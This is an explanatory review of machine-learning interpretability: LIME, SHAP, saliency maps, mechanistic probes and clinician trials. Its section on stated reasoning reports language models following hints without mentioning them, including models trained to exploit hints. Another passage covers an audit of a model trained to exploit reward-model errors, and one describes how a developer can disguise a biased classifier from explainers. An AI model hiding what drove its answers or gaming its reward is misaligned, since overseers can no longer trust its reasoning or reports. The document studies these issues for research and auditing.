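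*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. According to Rudin, three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. Fewer inputs also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

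Rudin argues that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model when their data come as tables of meaningful measurements, though many believe they do. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

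Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. An explanation may predict the model's outputs well but use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the approximation could have fitted well even if COMPAS made no separate use of race.

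There are several replies to Rudin. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that complex models often do achieve higher accuracy. Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tabular data, and a short list of rules cannot interpret an X-ray. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because one input can stand in for another, as a postcode can for race. Finally, an explanation that is wrong in some respects may still correctly answer a developer's question.

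For data in tables, a developer can choose between a complex model and a readable one by building both and comparing them on external data. If the complex model isn't clearly better, the readable one is the safer choice.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a complex model near a single input. To explain one patient's sepsis score, it works like this:

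1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record by adding random noise to the values.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with a penalty for using many measurements.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the importance of each measurement.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

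Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its weight and Ω(g) is the penalty. The explanation depends on how widely the copies vary around the patient. If risk rises with temperature up to 38°C and then levels off, a narrow range around a patient at 39°C makes temperature look irrelevant, while a wide range makes it look important. The random noise can also produce impossible patients, such as one whose lowest blood pressure is higher than their highest.

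Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who worked together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives a sepsis risk of 0.10 to a patient with neither fever (A) nor low blood pressure (B), 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both. To explain the 0.60, add the two features in each possible order and average what each one contributes:

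| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. This property is called completeness. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so SHAP, the most common tool for this method, estimates the values from a sample of them.

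Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces the feature with values from a baseline, such as a group of other patients. In the example, "without A" meant replacing fever with a normal temperature. If some patients in the baseline group also have a fever, the answer changes, although the model and the patient stay the same:

| Baseline group (nobody has low blood pressure) | Average risk in the group | Value of A | Value of B |
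|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a fever | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Half have a fever | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Everybody has a fever | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Fever is the more important feature when the baseline is healthy people, but it is irrelevant when the baseline is other feverish patients. Neither answer is a mistake, so an explanation is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

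A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient to show how strongly each pixel affects the output. Attackers also use gradients, to work out which pixel changes will fool a model.

A gradient can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a model's output equals the brightness of a spot up to a maximum of 1, and the spot has a brightness of 2. A slightly brighter or darker spot gives the same output, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline picture to the real one, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two. Starting from a black picture, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the spot's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. But with a black baseline, a black pixel always has a score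 of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the model relies on a dark area of an X-ray.

Other methods change the calculation to get clearer maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers and highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

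A saliency map shows which pixels are important, but not how the model uses them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that the model had recognised the dog.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been $42,000 instead of $38,000". A program searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision, often with a rule against changing features such as age. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by entering the new income. However, a smaller debt might also have reversed the decision, so a single counterfactual doesn't show that income was the main reason.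 Developers can manipulate these explanations too, according to *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021).

### Maps that ignore the model

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with more than 95% accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

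Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed even when every parameter was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A viewer could easily have missed the difference.

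*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test result depends on the task. Most pictures have one main object, and maps of very different networks may all highlight it. When the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. Its failure in 2018 is therefore a good reason not to trust its maps for ordinary photographs, but doesn't prove the method is useless everywhere. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

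### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. When each method ranked the 11 most important words for a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

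In 86% of their responses to conflicting explanations, practitioners in the study either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they did not know what to do.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model's output is 2A + B, and a patient has A = 1 and B = 10. The gradients are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A looks more important, because a one-unit increase in A changes the output more. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 2 for A and 10 for B, so B looks more important, because it accounts for more of the present output. Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide whether the effect of changing an input or its contribution to the present output matters more.

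*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This makes the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Retraining a model can also change its explanation. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information. One trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, as with the underspecified models described earlier. An explanation method that ranks the two tests must either change its ranking between the models or be wrong about one of them. It can avoid this only by leaving the tests unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this conflict for correlated features in general. A hospital that finds a new "most important" measurement after every update may be seeing this effect rather than a change in its patients.

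### Models built to look innocent

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these inputs and combined it with two classifiers. The system used race alone to predict whether a defendant was high-risk when the record was real, but switched to a harmless classifier based on a meaningless feature when the record was artificial.

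They tried this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set. Against SHAP, the trick removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless classifier used two meaningless features. On real records, the disguised classifiers still agreed with the racist one 100% of the time in the LIME version and 91% in the SHAP version.

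The experiment shows that a regulator can't clear a model on the basis of LIME or SHAP if the developer has a reason to cheat. It doesn't show that honest developers accidentally build models that fool these methods. A regulator could have exposed this classifier without any explanation method, by comparing its outputs for real defendants of different races.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the bias much better. A developer who knew which combination was being used might find a new way to hide the bias from it.

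### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, the attribution for each feature depends only on that feature's effect.

Completeness can make an explanation misleading. Suppose a model predicts risk from one measurement. The predicted risk is 30% at the baseline value of 2, falls to 10% at 4, and is back to 30% and still rising at 6, the patient's value. Completeness requires the measurement's attribution to equal the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline risk, which is zero. Yet a small increase in the measurement would raise the predicted risk. The attribution would also be zero in a model that predicts 30% for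 every value.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to tell from the explanation whether a feature matters near a particular patient. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a model in which it does, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one in which it doesn't. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then in the worst case

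sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves 1. The same limit applies to judging whether an increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem doesn't cover simple classes such as linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. It also concerns the worst case among all models a network could represent, and training might seldom produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could show how the outputs responded to moderate changes in one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Treating each pixel as a separate feature may have made the image tests unusually hard.

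Many users interpret SHAP values as predicting the effect of a small change, though a defender of SHAP can fairly reply that it compares a patient with a baseline and was never meant for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

One alternative is to change the feature many times and rerun the model each time. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for checking a specific suspicion.

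### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some papers treat this chain of thought as an explanation, including 16 of the 42 medical AI papers counted in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025).

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to do so but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

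Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of parameters hardly predicted it. Models acknowledged a hint about an illicitly obtained answer key 79% of the time, but they acknowledged a hint that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time.

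People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that an older judge model gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate close to Anthropic's, while a newer one gave a much higher rate for the same transcripts.

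The Redwood study tested 30 models. All ten Claude models in the study still followed hints, although Anthropic had stopped using the hint test because it believed its newer models no longer did. The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. Outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning for these and many other recent models, so the summaries may have left out some mentions of the hints.

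Models were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models might have found the correct answer without the hint, but the gap was still 19 points after excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that many explanations that fail the hint test by omitting the hint are incomplete rather than false. By other measures, more than half of these explanations were faithful in some models, and allowing more computation raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. These results are a good reason not to treat the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness. But an explanation that omits a colleague's guess for lack of space still doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether the answer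 depended on that guess.

Stated reasoning may be more informative on hard tasks, where a model needs the written steps. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When using the hint required a calculation, this happened barely more often than without a hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, suggests that reasoning may contain enough information for monitoring even if it leaves things out. A developer can therefore use the reasoning to find problems, but shouldn't assume that a factor had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

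### Explanations from inside the network

Researchers can also look at a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can predict which hospital a scan came from using the pneumonia model's activations, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it for the diagnosis.

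Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and rerunning the model. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the first number represents the hospital. Changing the activations to (0, 4) removes that information. If the predicted risk of pneumonia then falls from 70% to 30%, the prediction probably depended on the hospital. In a real network, the information is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers remove a combination of them and may accidentally remove other information too.

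A probe can find only what its designers thought to look for. Dictionary learning searches more broadly:

1. Record a model's activations on a large number of texts.
2. Train a second network to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are the features.
3. Read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and give it a label such as "medical emergencies".
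4. Check on new texts whether the label predicts when the feature is active.
5. Strengthen or switch off the feature, and check whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

The label is a guess until it passes the last two steps. For example, a feature that seems to represent emergencies might respond to any text with short, urgent sentences. The second network also can't rebuild the activations perfectly, so a fault may lie in what the features leave out.

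Researchers can draw too broad a conclusion even from a successful intervention. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted a language model's activations so that it could no longer recall a fact, then restored them one part at a time to see which part brought the answer back. They concluded that the middle layers store facts and are the best place to edit them. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that these results hardly predicted where editing would work best. Identifying the parts that can restore an answer is therefore not enough to show where to edit the model.

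### Checks before relying on an explanation

The right method depends on the question, and usually there is a direct way to check the answer:

| Question | Method | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| What would have reversed this decision? | Counterfactual | Enter the changed values |
| How does the output respond to a small change? | Gradient or LIME | Make the change and rerun the model |
| Why is this patient's score higher than other patients'? | Shapley values, with those patients as the baseline | Repeat with other reasonable baselines |
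| Which part of the picture mattered? | Grad-CAM | Replace that part with realistic content and rerun the model |
| Did something in the prompt influence the answer? | Stated reasoning, as a source of suspicions | Remove it and run the model several times |
| Does the model use a piece of internal information? | Probe or dictionary learning | Remove the information and rerun the model |

Suppose the developer of the pneumonia classifier wants to use saliency maps to look for shortcuts. These checks would show whether the maps are good enough:

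1. **Plant a known fault.** Train a copy of the model on scans in which a small mark appears only on pneumonia cases, and confirm that the copy relies on it. If the maps don't highlight the mark, they could also miss the metal token.
2. **Randomise the model.** If the maps look the same for a network with random parameters, choose another method.
3. **Vary the arbitrary choices.** Change the baseline and the random seed, and retrain the model. A feature that is important only with one setting needs more investigation.
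4. **Look at mistakes and wrong classes.** Compare the map for "pneumonia" with the map for "no pneumonia", including on scans that the model got wrong.
5. **Predict, then test.** Use the maps to predict how the output will respond to specific changes in randomly chosen scans, then make the changes. If all of 300 predictions are right, the rule of three supports an error rate below 1% for predictions of that kind.
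6. **Keep the test cases from the developer.** If the developer benefits from a reassuring explanation, an outsider should choose real scans and compare the model's outputs directly.

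## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an accurate explanation reduces risk only if somebody uses it to notice a mistake and then acts. Developers can find and repair faults before release, and users such as doctors can reject individual pieces of advice that rest on bad reasons. The evidence about developers consists mostly of individual discoveries and a few controlled tests, while researchers have studied users in dozens of randomised experiments.

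### A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the United States built models in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

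The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home, where they would have been in much greater danger. A held-out test could not have revealed this danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Learning the pattern would even have slightly improved the model's score.

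The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they decided not to use the network on patients because they couldn't read it to find what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also receive more intensive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

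Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 measurements and ten terms for pairs of measurements. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than for logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again, and a developer could delete or redraw it. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

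Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

This case supports Rudin's argument for readable models more than it supports post hoc explanations, because the developers read the model itself. The fault was also easy to recognise, since doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A false pattern that looked medically plausible could have gone unnoticed, even in a readable model.

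### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Post hoc explanations have exposed faults too. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted text markers near the edges of the films and the position of the patients' shoulders, and the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that the model relied strongly on whether a priest had visited the patient, so its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

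Such discoveries don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because missed shortcuts go unreported. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts themselves (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class, and trained models on the results. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to other pictures caused it to switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

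The study tested three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps, in four versions. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the tester defines, such as stripes. The third ranks the training examples by how much they influenced an output.

When the tester knew what to look for and had pictures that contained it, the saliency maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective at detecting the blurred background. The saliency maps also wrongly suggested that clean models relied on a planted signal. When the tester had only ordinary pictures, none of the methods could conclusively separate faulty models from clean ones. Developers are often in this position, since someone who doesn't suspect hospital tags has no reason to pick out the X-rays that have them.

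Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. No explanation method helped the other participants detect the faulty models. Among those who had been told, only TCAV helped, and only for shortcuts that were visible in the pictures.

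*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods can detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of methods. Both results could be true, because a calculation may pick up differences between explanations that a person would miss.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model. They trained it to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find the fault without being told what it was. Three succeeded, using dictionary learning, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The test doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the successful teams had access to the training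 data as well as the model's internals.

A company can run a test like this on its own developers. A colleague plants faults in some copies of a model, leaves other copies clean, and gives explanation tools to a random half of the developers. If that half finds more of the faults than the other half without rejecting more of the clean copies, the tools are worth using. The planted faults should include subtle ones, such as reliance on a blurred background, because many real shortcuts are harder to find than a bright hospital tag.

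### A biased model with honest heatmaps

Catching a model's errors from its explanations is harder for a doctor than for the model's developer, because the doctor sees one explanation at a time while treating a patient and can't look for patterns across thousands of them, as the developer can. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

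In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether such reviews work. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

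Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

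| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models hurt performance far more than the standard model improved it. Heatmaps reduced the 11.3-point loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have prevented some of the harm or none. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but this gain is also uncertain because the two intervals in the first row overlap for about two-thirds of their length.

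The heatmaps showed the fault. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted bones, whose density changes as people get older, instead of the lungs. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the collarbone needs to know that the model should rely on the lungs and that a patch elsewhere means its advice is unreliable.

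The study used written cases, so it measured diagnoses, not harm to patients. The researchers also chose the biased models' systematic errors, and clinicians might handle a commercial model's mistakes better or worse. But Jabbour and colleagues assigned the heatmaps at random, which makes their study much stronger evidence than a survey of whether doctors find heatmaps useful.

### The average effect of explanations

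Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people choosing between answers with help from AI. People who received advice with an explanation did considerably better than people who had no help (an effect size of 0.52, 4,589 participants), but this figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. They did only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation (an effect size of 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

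These effect sizes are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy between participants. If that standard deviation is 11 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means that explanations raise average accuracy by about one percentage point.

The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun:

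| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

In the studies at low risk, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for methods that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

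The results varied moderately between studies, so an average near zero could combine large benefits in some situations with harm in others. But most of the variation came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the remaining results agreed fairly well and still averaged only 0.10.

### Whether people find out that the advice was wrong

One possible reason for the small effect is that participants seldom learned whether the advice had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, tested this idea on 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. Vaccaro's team had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either only when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin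 with, and explanations didn't change this.

In a typical study, participants made 30 decisions in one session and never saw the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies told at least some participants the correct answer after each decision, which Berger and colleagues call outcome feedback. They found these effects among the studies in which the AI's advice came with explanations:

| | Effect size | 95% interval | Number of results |
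|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

A negative number means that people with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. This is a tougher comparison than Haag's, so the two meta-analyses don't contradict each other. In an invented example, people alone are right 70% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 76% without explanations and 77% with them. The result would be a gain of one point by Haag's method (77 minus 76) and a loss of three by Berger's (77 minus 80).

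It makes sense that feedback would help. A doctor who sees that the model was wrong every time its heatmap highlighted bone could learn to reject such advice. Without feedback, an explanation that seems reasonable only makes the advice more convincing. In the studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which fits this account.

But the result is a correlation, because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen easier tasks, more motivated participants or a less accurate AI, and any of these could have caused the difference. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The interval for studies with feedback also includes zero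 and is based on only 24 results.

Feedback is also harder to arrange in a clinic than in an experiment. If an eye-screening model wrongly clears a patient and the nurse agrees, the patient goes home and the nurse may never hear about the mistake. If the model wrongly refers a patient, a specialist will soon discover the error. Nurses would therefore learn about the model's false alarms but not its misses, and could end up trusting it most when it clears a patient. A clinic could avoid this by having a specialist check a random sample of cleared patients' photographs and telling the nurses the results.

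### Favourable results from doctors

Some experiments with specialists have found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 pictures each. The AI explained its advice by naming the features dermatologists use and marking them on the picture. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

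Every dermatologist saw the pictures first with plain advice and then again with explanations, so part of the gain may have come from looking twice. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but a second look could help even without a clear memory of the first. A group that saw the pictures twice with plain advice would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the improvement was similar in size (84.0% to 86.3%) but not statistically significant.

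*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by the same research group, found that explanations barely improved accuracy. In it, 116 clinicians used a previous version of the system. The AI's advice alone raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a further gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Yet with explanations, the clinicians' trust in the AI rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. They also agreed with the AI's wrong answers somewhat more often (67.9% instead of 63.0%), although this difference could also be chance.

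Language models can generate explanations of their advice in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

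However, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% when it gave a plain answer, and in 65% when it listed five diagnoses (counting only the first). Radiologists with the step-by-step version therefore received better advice as well as longer explanations. Spitzer and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But the benefit was no longer statistically significant when they compared only cases where the advice was equally good in every format. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format mattered most.

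Radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw a plain answer. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the first one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected wrong advice much more often with the reasoning than with the list, but no more often than with a plain answer. A long list may look complete and discourage doctors from considering other possibilities.

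Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and concluded that the methods of this research remain fragile. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions. Highlighted areas more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The dermatology results, where explanations used medical concepts, and Jabbour's result with heatmaps both fit this pattern. The pattern is a reason to test concept-based explanations first, but the evidence is still too fragile to assume they work.

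### Accepting more advice without judging it better

An explanation can make people's judgments more accurate without helping them catch the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, people will make fewer mistakes just by agreeing with it more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated catching errors from agreeing more often in an experiment with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 cars with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

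Participants who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those without explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases.

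The table compares participants who saw only the advice with those who also saw explanations and separate assessments, per 100 decisions:

| | Advice only | With explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Rejected correct advice | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9 | 8.9 |

The number of right decisions (the first and last rows together) rose from about 62 to 67 out of 100. But participants could have been right 75 times by always following the advice, and the fuller display mainly moved them closer to doing that. It barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. They followed correct advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 percentage points with the plain display and 13 with the fuller one.

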